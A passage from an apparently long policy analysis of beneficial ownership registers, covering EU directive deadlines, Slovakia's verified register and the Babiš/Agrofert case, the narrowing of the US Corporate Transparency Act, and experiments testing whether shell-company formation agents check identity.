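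Unlike the UK identity checks, this verifies ownership, at least in principle. If a registrar asked Pell for any power of attorney, she would have to hand over the evidence or tell a second, more specific lie. But the registrar would first need a reason to pick Tarn Street out of perhaps a million small companies. An inspection of the company's office would probably find nothing, because Reeve keeps the papers in his own desk elsewhere. Much will depend on how many investigators each state hires, which the directive does not specify. Slovakia's separate register of companies that receive public money relies on outside professionals to verify ownership.

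A bank must compare what it knows about a customer with the register. If it concludes that an entry is wrong, it must invite the customer to correct it within 14 days. When a bank or public authority reports a discrepancy, the registrar has 30 working days to act on it, or to record why a complex case will take longer. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the entry must carry a warning visible to everyone with access, including journalists. The fifth directive already required banks to report discrepancies, but the fixed deadlines and the compulsory warning are new.

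This is probably the best chance of finding Reeve. He operates Tarn Street's account, so the bank could notice that the person moving the money is not the declared owner. It might accept that he is helping a retired friend with her paperwork, but it would still learn more from the account history than the registrar learns from the company's filing. The duty is less useful if a company has no EU bank account, or if the owner gives instructions only through the nominee.

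If a company cannot identify an owner, or has good reason to doubt that the people it has identified are the owners, it must file a statement explaining why. It must also give the details of all its senior managers. The older directives treated these managers as beneficial owners by default, but the new rules distinguish between the two. The UK has no such fallback for British companies. Authorities and professional regulators can see the statement. Banks can see it only if they report a discrepancy or prove that they have tried to find the owner themselves, and the directive does not list journalists among those who can see it.

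This fallback would never apply to Tarn Street, because Pell claims to be the owner. It will be more useful for companies with many small shareholders, or with records too poor to identify an owner, because investigators will at least have the names of people who should know how the company works.

The EU's requirements take effect in stages, although states can introduce theirs sooner.

| Date | What must be in place |
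|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Basic access for people with a legitimate interest |
| 10 July 2026 | Detailed rules on who qualifies, how they apply and which owners are exempt |
| 10 November 2026 | Decisions within 12 working days |
| 10 July 2027 | The common definition, nominee disclosure, registrars' new duties and powers, the new discrepancy rules, the separate listing of senior managers and registration of foreign companies |
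| 10 July 2028 | Commission recommendations on how to verify owners and report discrepancies |

The Commission also missed its July 2025 deadline to set a standard filing format and a checklist of the minimum that registrars should examine. In January 2026 it was still consulting on a draft, according to CCCI's *Public Consultation of the European Commission* (2026), a notice from Cyprus's chamber of commerce. Its advice on verification methods is not due until a year after the duty to verify begins, so each registrar will at first have to work out for itself how to tell an owner from a nominee.

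## Slovakia's register of companies that receive public money

Slovakia began trying to tell owners from nominees ten years before the EU's 2027 deadline, but only for companies that want public money. Since 1 February 2017, such a company has had to hire an outside professional to identify its beneficial owner and publish the reasoning. Anyone who doubts the identification can ask a court to examine it, and the company must then prove it is correct.

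Before the register, Slovaks saw the role of companies with opaque ownership in public procurement as a serious problem, according to *Register partnerov verejného sektora a odhaľovanie vlastníckych štruktúr spoločností* (Zigo, 2021). The "anti-shell law" replaced an older register limited to procurement (The Slovak Spectator, 2017). The law covers private companies that supply goods or services to public bodies, buy public assets or receive certain public funding.

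Companies do not have to register for small contracts. Podnikajte.sk's *Registration in the Register of Public Sector Partners* gives the example of a company with two contracts, worth €90,000 and €50,000. It need not register, because the law does not add separate contracts together. It must register if an amendment to the first contract raises its value to €100,000. A company could therefore stay off the register by splitting a job into smaller contracts, if the public body cooperated. A 2019 amendment to the law also exempted banks and other financial institutions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2019).

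### What the verifier must do

A company must register through a verifier based in Slovakia, who can be a lawyer, notary, auditor, bank or tax adviser. Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers* reports that lawyers do the vast majority of this work. A Slovak verifier has to identify the owner, whereas the UK's agents for overseas companies only confirm what a company declares. The law firm bnt explains that the verifier must act with due care and does not have to follow the client's instructions.

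The verifier sets out the company's ownership and management structure in a public document and explains how that structure leads to the named person. For a complicated foreign group, the document may draw on dozens of shareholder lists, meeting minutes, financial statements and legal opinions, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Ultimate Beneficial Owner Registration in Slovakia*. The District Court in Žilina, which keeps the register, then has five days to enter the company.

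Slovakia uses the EU definition of a beneficial owner but has a stronger rule on joint control. The law presumes that some groups, such as relatives or shareholders who have voted alike, act together, and it counts their stakes jointly. This helps with the case of five friends who each hold 20%, because nobody has to find a written agreement between them.

The penalties below combine Open Ownership's account with a 2017 summary by the advisory firm VGD (2017).

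| Who | Possible penalty |
|---|---|
| The company | A fine of up to everything it gained from its public contracts, or up to €1 million if nobody can work that out; removal from the register; cancellation of current contracts |
| Its directors | A fine of up to €100,000 and a three-year ban from running any company |
| The verifier | A fine of €10,000 to €100,000 for not acting independently, and liability for the directors' fine if they do not pay |

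In *Sankcie v zmysle zákona o registri partnerov verejného sektora a ich primeranosť*, Lacko questions whether every breach needs equally strict punishment. The concern is fair, because losing all public work could close a construction company whose only fault was a late update.

### Challenges and the burden of proof

Anyone can challenge an entry. If the court finds the challenge reasonable, it opens proceedings in which the company must show that its information is correct. The justification is that the company has the best access to the facts and its owners gain most from the ownership.

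If Tarn Street were a Slovak company selling its flat to a local council for €200,000, Joan Pell would need a verifier. A careless lawyer in that role might accept her share certificate and name her as the owner. But if a journalist then gave the court good reason to doubt the entry, Pell would have to prove that the company was really hers, even if nobody had found the papers in Martin Reeve's desk. If she failed, Tarn Street would lose its place on the register.

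The court can also examine whether a listed owner could have acquired the stake and whether they really receive the profits. A retired bookkeeper who earns £1,000 a year from a company that owns a flat would have trouble on both points. The proceedings are not meant to investigate owners' wealth in general, the court's president, Jaroslav Macek, wrote in *Odpovede predsedu Okresného súdu v Žiline Jaroslava Maceka na otázky Denníka N*, his answers to a newspaper's questions from around 2019.

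In a 2018 case, a court examined who owned Infra Services, a contractor whose invoices made up 64% of the costs of Bratislava's water utility. Two men had bought 49% of the company with a €17 million loan, and the court ordered them to disclose all the details of the loan. According to symsite.sk's *Courts to find out who siphons funds out of BVS* (2018), the judges wanted to know whether the two were the real owners or fronts for a wealthy businessman. Loan papers can help answer that because they can show who guaranteed or repaid the money, which a share certificate does not.

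### Agrofert and Andrej Babiš

The register's best-known entry concerns Andrej Babiš, the Czech politician who founded the Agrofert group in 1993. Agrofert grew to more than 250 subsidiaries in farming, food, chemicals and the media. When a new Czech law stopped ministers from controlling media companies, Babiš moved all his Agrofert shares into two trusts in February 2017. One received 565 shares (89.97%) and the other 63 (10.03%). When Babiš became prime minister later that year, he was no longer the legal owner of any Agrofert shares.

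Agrofert also did business with the Slovak public sector, so it needed a verifier there. The verifier's document, dated 30 June 2017, led to a register entry listing five beneficial owners, including Babiš. Campaigners at the Czech branch of Transparency International found the entry in 2018. Transparency International's *Andrej Babiš is our controlling person (beneficial owner), says Agrofert* points out that he could remove the other four and that nobody could remove him. The campaigners could not have found this in the Czech register of beneficial owners, because it was closed to the public.

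The transfer changed the legal owner, but Babiš was still connected to the company in several ways. He had the power of removal, his wife helped control the trusts, and Slovak law presumes that relatives act together. The shares would also return to him when he left office. A test based only on whose name the shares were in would have identified only the trusts. The power of removal resembles Reeve's hold over Pell through her undated resignation letter, except that Agrofert's verifier disclosed it.

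Agrofert denied that Babiš controlled its Slovak companies and accused the campaigners of deliberately misinterpreting the Slovak legal term, which literally means "end user of benefits". The definition does cover people who benefit from a company as well as people who control it, so the entry alone did not prove control. Open Ownership notes that Babiš could dismiss trustees if they breached their duties, which is a narrower power than dismissing them at will. The campaigners' later summaries go further than the entry. Transparency International (2021), for instance, calls Babiš the sole beneficial owner of the trusts, although the entry named five people. Still, his power to remove trustees, his spouse's controlling position and his right to get the shares back are together strong evidence that he had not given up the company.

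The verifier's behaviour is good evidence for the design. According to the Prague Business Journal, the law firm that prepared the documents represented Agrofert. The firm named Babiš even though Agrofert was publicly insisting that he had given up the company. Liability probably helped, but omitting such a famous owner would have been unusually risky, and a verifier might be more tempted to leave out an obscure one.

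Transparency International reports that the German register omitted Babiš from an Agrofert subsidiary's entry until campaigners complained. The UK register, which checked very little at the time, did record him as having decisive influence, according to CNN Prima News' *Babiš je koncový příjemce výhod koncernu i jeho dceřiných firem*. A strict verifier is not always necessary, because some companies file honestly without one.

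The discovery had its main consequences in Czechia and the EU. The campaigners complained to the European Commission in September 2018, and by December a leaked Commission legal opinion had found a conflict of interest. A leaked audit in late 2019 concluded that Babiš directly controlled the trusts and that Agrofert should not have received €17.6 million in EU subsidies. Babiš and Agrofert denied wrongdoing. In September 2021 a Czech court refused Agrofert's request to restart subsidies that the authorities had paused. The Czech register also came to list Babiš, under a new definition that included anyone who ultimately receives a company's benefits. Agrofert's spokesman said nothing had changed in practice and that Babiš did not run the group.

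An official extract for a farming cooperative, *Výpis z registra partnerov verejného sektora* (Register partnerov verejného sektora, 2025), lists Babiš as a beneficial owner since July 2017 and shows no challenge or fine. His wife and three others were also listed until 31 January 2025. A July 2025 extract for another company, PEZA, lists only Babiš (Register partnerov verejného sektora).

### The new trust in 2026

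Babiš became prime minister again in December 2025. The Czech register still listed him as Agrofert's sole owner on 16 December, the day before it closed to the public, according to Brno Daily (2025). On 20 February 2026 Agrofert announced that a new trust, the RSVP Trust, had taken over. Agrofert (2026) described the trust and its trustee, Wilfried Elbs, as entirely independent of Babiš.

In a letter of 20 May, *Žádost o dodatečné informace a právní posouzení* (2026), the European Commission asked the Czech authorities for the trust's statute, any instructions its managers had to follow and a full legal assessment. It noted that the trust covered only Agrofert, and said it understood that two other businesses, SynBiol and Hartenberg Holding, remained under Babiš's direct control. The Czech authorities were to claim no EU money for projects chosen since 9 December 2025 that involved any of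 these companies.

In July the Czech news site Seznam Zprávy reported that European prosecutors had opened an investigation into the subsidies, according to Reuters' *European prosecutors investigate Czech PM Babis subsidy case, report says*. Babiš has repeatedly said that the trust goes beyond what Czech and EU rules require. On 8 September the Commission confirmed its view that the trust did not adequately resolve his potential conflict of interest. A Czech agency put the suspended payments at €3.18 million, according to Májek's *Komise potvrdila možný střet zájmů Babiše* (2026). The Commission's agriculture department repeated the conclusion in a letter that Transparency International published in October, according to Novinky's *Babiš je ve střetu zájmů, potvrdila Evropská komise* (2026).

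These findings do not establish that Babiš controls the new trust. The Commission was applying conflict-of-interest rules, and a politician can have an interest in a company's success without giving it orders.

### How often anyone challenges an entry

By June 2020 the register held 28,358 companies and 78,608 beneficial owners, according to Open Ownership (2020). Macek's figures are from about a year earlier, when the register held about 18,000 companies. By then, people outside the court had filed 45 challenges and the court had begun 26 cases itself, so about 0.4% of companies had faced either.

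Macek took the low number as a sign that the overwhelming majority of companies had told the truth, and the court had closed a fair number of cases because the entry proved correct. But few people were checking the entries. Journalists, two in particular, filed the most challenges, and some others seemed to come from business rivals or feuding shareholders. Most challengers gave the court no more help after filing. A better measure of accuracy would be how many randomly chosen entries prove correct at a hearing.

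Stronger evidence comes from Macek's report that some companies asked to leave the register during proceedings because they did not want to reveal who was behind them, even though leaving meant they could no longer do business with the state. If nobody had checked the register's entries, these companies could have kept their state contracts without revealing this.

But the process was slow. The court had imposed no fines when Macek gave his answers, and he wanted more judges and a team of investigators. In one case that reached the Slovak Constitutional Court, the district court opened proceedings within four weeks of a challenge in March 2018, but the company and its listed owner were still contesting the outcome in November 2021.

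Some of the disputes concerned the verifiers, whom the companies choose and pay. The law prohibits certain ties between a verifier and the company. According to a judgment of the Slovak Supreme Court (Najvyšší súd SR), Transparency International's Slovak branch questioned the verification of a press distributor in August 2018, and the Žilina court imposed a fine a year later. Another case before the Supreme Court involved a complaint that a verifying lawyer and the owner he had verified were both shareholders and directors of an auction company.

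Outsiders can find shared companies like this in public records, but dependence on a client's fees is harder to police. The farming cooperative's extract shows 15 verifications between January 2018 and February 2025, all during one law firm's tenure. A firm that has worked with a client for that long should know the client's structure well, but it also has a reason to keep the client happy.

### Extending the design to all companies

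Most Slovak companies receive no public contracts and list their owners in the ordinary commercial register instead. Open Government Partnership's *Publishing Beneficial Ownership Data in a Single Registry* finds that those entries are not effectively checked before or after filing. The justice ministry promised to propose a way of linking the two registers by June 2024. According to the law firm ULC Carnogursky (2026), Slovakia amended its money-laundering law in 2026 to fix weaknesses in how owners are identified and verified, and created a register of foreign trusts.

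Cost is the obvious objection to requiring a verifier for every company. Macek answered that nobody has to trade with the state, and that taxpayers may reasonably ask where their money ends up. This justifies the cost for public contractors but not for a corner shop. If verification cost only £100 a year per company, the roughly four million companies on the UK register in 2018 would pay £400 million a year. That is about 20 times the official estimate of what the UK's entire 2023 reform costs business. If challenges were as frequent as in Slovakia, the courts would also face nearly 16,000 cases.

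The penalties would need to change as well. Slovakia can threaten a contractor with the loss of its public income, but Tarn Street has no public income to lose. A government would have to make something else depend on a truthful entry in the register, such as the right to buy land or keep a bank account.

The reversed burden of proof would be easier to extend, because it costs little until somebody raises a reasonable doubt. Governments could then reserve compulsory verifiers for riskier companies. But challengers need to see the entries, and after the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling, public access is easier to justify for companies that receive public money than for other companies.

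## The US Corporate Transparency Act and its reduction to foreign companies

The United States began collecting beneficial ownership information nationwide in January 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted almost every company it had required to report. Unlike Slovakia's register, the American one was closed to the public, had no outside professional vouching for its entries, and covered small shops as well as government contractors. The remaining rule applies only to companies formed abroad, so a foreign owner can avoid it by forming a company in an American state.

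### What a state asks when someone forms a company

Americans form companies under state law, and the US has no national equivalent of the UK's Companies House. To create a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware, someone files a certificate giving the company's name and the name and address of a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers for it. Delaware, where there is now a proposal for AI-run companies, does not ask who owns or manages the LLC. The company must give its agent the name of a human contact, but that person need not own any of the company.

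Some states require more. California, for example, makes an LLC name its managers, or its members if it has no managers. But a manager may be an employee or a nominee, and a member may be another company. If Martin Reeve formed Tarn Street as a Delaware LLC, the state's file could leave out both his name and Joan Pell's, while the UK register would at least show Pell.

Congress wrote in the Corporate Transparency Act that people form more than two million corporations and LLCs in the United States each year, and that most or all states do not ask who owns them. It described criminals who layer companies inside one another like Russian nesting dolls. It wanted a federal standard that would help investigators and bring the country into line with international rules. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto, according to *FinCEN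 Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### The original rule

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, wrote the detailed reporting rule and ran the database. A company that had to file was called a "reporting company", and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) describes the two original kinds. A domestic reporting company was a corporation, LLC or similar entity created by filing a document with a state or tribal office. A foreign reporting company was one formed under another country's law and registered to do business in a state.

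The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation. Many of these, such as banks, insurers and companies with publicly traded shares, already answer to a regulator. The exemptions also covered any company with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in annual US sales and a physical office there. Such a company is unlikely to be a shell. The duty therefore fell mainly on small companies, which include most family businesses and nearly every shell company.

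A beneficial owner was anyone who, directly or indirectly, owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. FinCEN's rule automatically treated senior officers as having substantial control, along with people who could appoint or remove them and people with substantial influence over important decisions. Four partners with exactly 25% each would all qualify, though none would meet the UK's "more than 25%" test for shares. Because senior officers counted, almost every company had somebody to name, whereas a British company can declare that it has nobody to name. The disadvantage was that a hired chief executive with no shares was reported as a beneficial owner, while the EU's new rules distinguish managers from beneficial owners.

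The Act excludes anyone acting as a nominee for another person from its definition of a beneficial owner, so Tarn Street should have reported Reeve, not Pell. As in the UK, the company itself decided who met the definition.

The company filed each owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document number, with an image of the document. Companies formed from 2024 onward also had to report the "company applicant", the person who filed the formation papers or directed the filing. This could have given investigators a lead to whoever set up a shell company, even if the company had declared a false owner.

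The company certified that its report was true, correct and complete, but nobody had to check. The Act required other agencies to help FinCEN keep the database accurate where practicable, but it created nothing like the Slovak verifier or the later British identity check. The image of an identity document would have made it harder to invent an owner, but Reeve could still have uploaded a scan of Pell's driving licence himself.

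Anyone who wilfully filed false information or failed to file faced civil penalties of up to $500 a day before inflation adjustments, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. People who corrected a mistaken report within 90 days generally faced no penalty.

Federal agencies could search the database for national security, intelligence or law enforcement work. State and local police needed a court's permission. Foreign authorities had to go through a US agency, and banks could use the data for customer checks only if the company agreed. Journalists and the public had no access. An official who disclosed an entry without authority faced up to five years in prison, a longer maximum sentence than the one for filing false information.

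This secrecy avoids most of the harm that led the Court of Justice to strike down public access in the EU. It also ruled out an American version of OpenLux or of Global Witness's search for suspicious patterns, which left FinCEN and the other authorised users to find any errors.

### The injunctions and the two Treasury rules

Filing opened on 1 January 2024. Existing companies had a year to file, companies formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30 days. A month before the main deadline, a court stopped the whole programme.

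| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | A federal court in Texas blocks the Act nationwide in the *Texas Top Cop Shop* case |
| 7 January 2025 | Another Texas judge also suspends the reporting rule, in the *Smith* case |
| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court lifts the first order while the appeal continues, but the second still applies |
| 18 February 2025 | The *Smith* court suspends its own order, and FinCEN sets a new deadline of 21 March |
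| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury announces that it will not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies |
| 26 March 2025 | An interim rule exempts domestic companies and US owners |
| 16 December 2025 | A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, upholds the Act in a separate case from Alabama |
| 14 August 2026 | The final rule takes effect |
| 5 October 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to hear two challenges to the Act |
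| 27 October 2026 | Twenty states and the District of Columbia sue to overturn both Treasury rules |

The constitutional dispute was about whether Congress can impose such a duty on companies that exist under state law. Leddy explains in *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up* that the Eleventh Circuit upheld the duty under Congress's power to regulate commerce, because the Act regulates economic activity. The court also rejected the claim that the reporting duty was on its face an unreasonable search. Half the states then asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, arguing that corporations are created by state law and that the ruling would let Congress regulate every one of them.

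By then the government had exempted nearly everyone who objected. It asked the Supreme Court to decline the Alabama case because the new rule might have made it moot, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*. The Court declined it on the first day of its new term, MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports. This left the Eleventh Circuit's decision in place without a Supreme Court ruling on the case, and that decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Similar cases were still unresolved in two other appeals courts in July 2026, one of them on hold until the Treasury finished its rule.

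None of this litigation decided whether the Treasury may switch off most of the Act. That is the subject of the October lawsuit.

The final rule keeps the interim exemptions and adds some. According to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), foreign companies no longer have to report company applicants who are US persons, and US persons with a personal FinCEN identification number no longer have to keep their details up to date.

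The original rule covered about 32 million companies, and the narrowed one covers about 20,000, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The second figure is probably a little low, because in FinCEN's notice it is an estimate of the foreign companies that still had to file and had not done so in 2024, which would exclude those that had already filed. FinCEN expected about 5,000 new filers a year after that. The notice also equates the 20,000 with 0.6% of the original total, which looks like an error for 0.06%. On any of these figures, the exemption covers more than 99% of the companies.

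### The argument from cost

"Treasury is eliminating a burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN estimates that a first report takes 90 minutes and costs about $82 for a company with a simple structure, and takes almost 11 hours and costs about $2,600 for one with a complicated structure. It had expected filings, including updates, to cost $22.7 billion in the first year and $5.6 billion in each later year.

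In the interim rule, FinCEN claims savings of about $9 billion a year, which is too high by its own figures. The $9 billion is the average annual cost of the original rule over its first five years: $22.7 billion plus four years at $5.6 billion, divided by five. But FinCEN also estimated that companies had already incurred about 40% of the first-year cost by the end of 2024, which an exemption cannot recover. Excluding that amount, the average saving is about $7.2 billion a year.

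That is still a lot of money, and honest people would pay most of it. The Treasury's case is stronger because the filings were unchecked, so an owner like Reeve could have met the requirement by giving Pell's name. A government might reasonably doubt that tens of millions of such declarations are worth several billion dollars a year.

The collapse in new Scottish limited partnerships after they had to declare their owners suggests that even unchecked declarations can be useful. The United States never found out whether its own rule would have had a similar effect, because the courts and then the Treasury stopped it before most companies had filed. FinCEN admitted in the interim rule that it had been unable to do the analysis needed to value the lost information, and that its earlier estimates were partly speculative.

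The rule does burden small businesses, as critics complain, but Congress chose that outcome when it exempted companies with more than 20 employees and $5 million in sales, and a law aimed at shell companies has to cover small ones. Narrower changes could have eased the burden, such as a shorter form for companies with one owner, or an exemption for companies with an American owner and a payroll.

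### The power to exempt

The Treasury also relies on the text of the Act, which lets the Secretary exempt any "entity or class of entities" after deciding that their reports "would not serve the public interest" and "would not be highly useful" to agencies fighting money laundering, terrorist financing, serious tax fraud and other crimes. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing, and both did.

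The literal reading of "class of entities" is a serious argument for the exemption, since the phrase sets no upper limit on size and domestic companies are a class. The states reply that no Congress would create a national reporting system and also let one official exempt over 99.9% of the companies in it. In their complaint, they call the result an effective repeal (The Dispute Index, *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, who leads the case with Illinois, says the rule also makes it harder for state investigators to trace money (Nguyen, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*, 2026).

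The two conditions for an exemption are a better test than the size of the class. According to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, the Treasury defends the final rule as a balance between useful information and the burden on business. Cost can fairly count under the first condition, "public interest", but the Act requires both conditions to be met, and the second does not mention cost. If the reports would be highly useful to investigators, the Secretary cannot exempt the companies, however expensive the reports are. The Act also tells the Secretary to minimise burdens on reporting companies, but that instruction is about how to collect the information.

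The interim rule offers little evidence on usefulness beyond the three officials' agreement. It acknowledges that the exemption could create illicit finance risks and that the Treasury's own 2022 assessment had called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness. The Treasury could argue that reports from honest small businesses are rarely useful. That is probably true of any one report, as it is of most tax returns, but nobody can tell in advance which reports will be useful.

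FinCEN defends keeping foreign companies in the system by arguing that Congress saw a special danger abroad. It cites two exemptions in the Act, one for inactive companies and one for companies that assist charities, that are unavailable to companies with a foreign owner. These limits do show concern about foreign owners, but the final rule depends on where the company was formed. An inactive Delaware company owned by a Russian businessman had to report him under the Act, but no longer has to under the final rule.

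| Company | Owner | Reports the owner under the 2024 rule? | Reports the owner now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC | American | Yes | No |
| Delaware LLC | British | Yes | No |
| British Virgin Islands company registered in a state | British | Yes | Yes |
| British Virgin Islands company registered in a state | American | Yes | No |

(The table assumes that no other exemption applies.)

Reeve could choose the second row by paying for a Delaware filing. If he preferred an offshore company, he could pay an American nominee to claim to own it. The company would then file a report that named no owner, just as an honest company would if its only owner were American. The foreign rule is therefore weakest against the people the Treasury kept it for. It still covers foreign companies that need to register in their own name, and some of them will report truthfully, but a careful criminal has no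 reason to do so.

FinCEN also cites a FATF study in which most of the shell-company cases involved a company from a foreign jurisdiction. The cases come from many countries, so "foreign" can include an American shell company under investigation in, say, Germany.

Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S. told Leddy that the exemption obstructs investigations of drug cartels' finances while the administration claims to be pressing the cartels hard. The FACT Coalition, an alliance against financial secrecy, warned that FATF could censure the United States in the evaluation now under way. FATF accepts alternatives to a register, but the authorities probably cannot get access fast enough to bank records scattered across thousands of institutions.

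The Treasury calls the exemption permanent, but a later Secretary could withdraw it with a new regulation, and the Oregon court could strike it down. The 25 states that oppose the Act made this point to the Supreme Court when they asked for a final ruling. Opponents in Congress have sought a more lasting solution, and a House committee was due to consider a bill to repeal the Act, according to Leddy in *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*.

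### Deleting the data already filed

FinCEN plans to remove, all at once, the information it would not have collected if the final rule had applied from the start. Based on FinCEN's 40% figure, about 13 million companies filed in 2024, assuming their costs were typical.

The Treasury's announcement understates this deletion by describing it as removing what US persons reported. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers information associated with domestic companies, and so presumably their foreign owners. FinCEN will look for Americans among the owners of foreign companies by checking for signs such as a US passport or driver's licence. It does not intend to repeat the deletion, so Americans' details in filings made after 10 February 2027 will stay in the database.

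It is not known whether FinCEN has started the deletion, according to the law firm Sidley's note on the October lawsuit, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. FinCEN will not confirm individual deletions but will post a notice on its website when it has finished, according to Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*. The states want the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. They argue that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules and destroy information that investigators use.

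Waiting for the Oregon court to rule would do little harm compared with deleting the data now, provided that FinCEN kept it secure. The case for deletion is reasonable, because the database holds addresses and identity documents belonging to millions of people who no longer have to provide them, and a breach would expose them all. But deleted files would stay lost even if a court restored the reporting duty, and old entries can matter even when they are false. If Tarn Street had named Pell in 2024, prosecutors who later found Reeve's papers could have charged a false statement. In the Chester Ventures case in the UK, the best clue was the name of a former owner.

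### Who still learns the owner's name

American investigators traced company owners before 2024, and most of the sources they used still exist. A different person learns the owner's name from each source, often long after the company was formed.

| Source | Who learns the name | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customer checks | The bank | When the company first opens an account there |
| FinCEN's remaining register | FinCEN and agencies with access | Within 30 days of a foreign company's registration in a state |
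| Real estate reporting rule, where it is in force | FinCEN | About a month after the purchase |
| New York's LLC law | New York's Department of State | Within 30 days of a new foreign LLC's registration |
| Subpoena | The investigator or litigant who obtains it | After an investigation or lawsuit begins |

Since 2018, banks have had to ask a company to name anyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who runs it. The bank verifies that these people exist, but it can generally accept the company's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt it. The Treasury cites these checks as a safeguard that makes the exemption less risky. In February 2026, FinCEN relaxed them. Banks used to check a company every time it opened an account. Now they have to check only when the company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the information they hold,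 or when their own risk procedures require it. FinCEN's reasons included industry complaints about the burden, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Grants Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*.

The change is modest, since asking a customer the same question each time it opens another account is rarely useful. Further changes may follow, because the Act requires FinCEN to revise the bank rule and FinCEN has said it will now return to that work.

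A bank may also notice that Reeve operates Tarn Street's account. But it has no general duty to tell the police who owns its customers, and a company with no US account never goes through the check.

**Property purchases.** In 2024 FinCEN issued a rule for homes that companies and trusts buy without a mortgage from a regulated lender. The professional who handles the closing, often a title company, must report the buyer's beneficial owners to FinCEN. The rule applies to domestic companies too, and would cover a purchase like Tarn Street's, which bought its flat outright. FinCEN postponed the start from December 2025 to 1 March 2026. Title companies sued in Texas and Florida to overturn the rule, and its legal status has been disputed since, so an investigator cannot assume that a report exists for a particular sale. Even if one does, the professional could have relied on what the buyer certified,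 and Pell could sign the certificate.

New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It was meant to give the state its own record of who owns LLCs, but it uses the federal Act's definition of a reporting company. When the Treasury removed domestic companies from the federal system, New York's law also narrowed to LLCs formed abroad that register in the state. Legislators passed a bill to separate the two definitions, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The state keeps the names it collects confidential.

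An investigator can use a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, to get records from a bank, an accountant or a registered agent. These records can include evidence that a register would not contain, such as Reeve's power of attorney or the payments to Pell. The process can take a long time, and the investigator has to know whom to ask. A Delaware LLC's public file may name only its registered agent, who may know only the customer who pays the annual fee. If that customer is another LLC in another state, the investigator has to start again there. Once investigators have a suspect's name, FinCEN can shorten the search in money-laundering and terrorism cases by asking thousands of banks at once whether they hold accounts for that suspect.

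## Field experiments on firms that sell shell companies

An investigator who traces a company to its formation agent can learn only what the agent asked its customer. FATF's standard therefore expects agents to collect proof of identity. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do this in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Their team posed as customers who wanted a confidential company and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries. Sharman had approached 54 agents in 22 countries for a similar but smaller study, *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (2010).

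### How the experiment worked

No official list of formation agents exists, so the team searched the web for them in every country. Nearly half of the firms it found were American. The 2012 report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, which has the same title as the book but slightly different totals, describes the method. The team invented 21 consultants, each with a name common in his supposed home country. Each consultant wrote to firms that he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He then asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he needed to send. If a firm did not answer within about a week, he wrote again.

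The researchers randomly chose which version of the email each firm received. In the comparison version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions added a warning sign, a mention of the rules or an offer of money. Because thousands of firms were assigned at random, careful and careless ones should be spread evenly across the versions, so a difference in replies too large to be due to chance must come from the email.

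Two people independently classified every reply, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The team repeated the exercise in 2020–21, and *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. The percentages in the paper do not add up to exactly 100.

| What the firm did | First round | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a certified copy of photo ID (compliant) | 9.7% | 5.6% |
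| Asked for weaker identification (partly compliant) | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company and asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Did not reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |

Among the firms that replied in the first round, 48% did not ask for certified identification and 22% asked for no identification at all. One American firm told a customer that it needed only the name he wanted for his company.

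The researchers summarise these rates in a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of approaches a customer must make before a firm offers a company without asking for identification. It is 1 divided by the share of approaches that produce such an offer, so a 5% share gives a count of 20. In the first round, the count was between 11 and 12. A customer with a one-in-twelve chance each time has about a 65% chance of getting such an offer within 12 emails.

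The count is generous to the agents because it treats silence, refusal and a request for an uncertified passport scan as if the rule had worked. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) use a stricter count in *Anonymous shell companies* and conclude that a criminal would succeed within four attempts on average. They count firms that asked for uncertified photo ID among the successes. An uncertified copy is easier to forge, but it still gives the police a lead, so "untraceable" is too strong a word for those companies.

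### Tax havens did better than rich countries

The Dodgy Shopping Count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD figure is about 10 in the 2022 paper, probably because that paper includes the large American sample. Allred and colleagues give the underlying rates for 1,639 firms, apparently from mostly the same emails.

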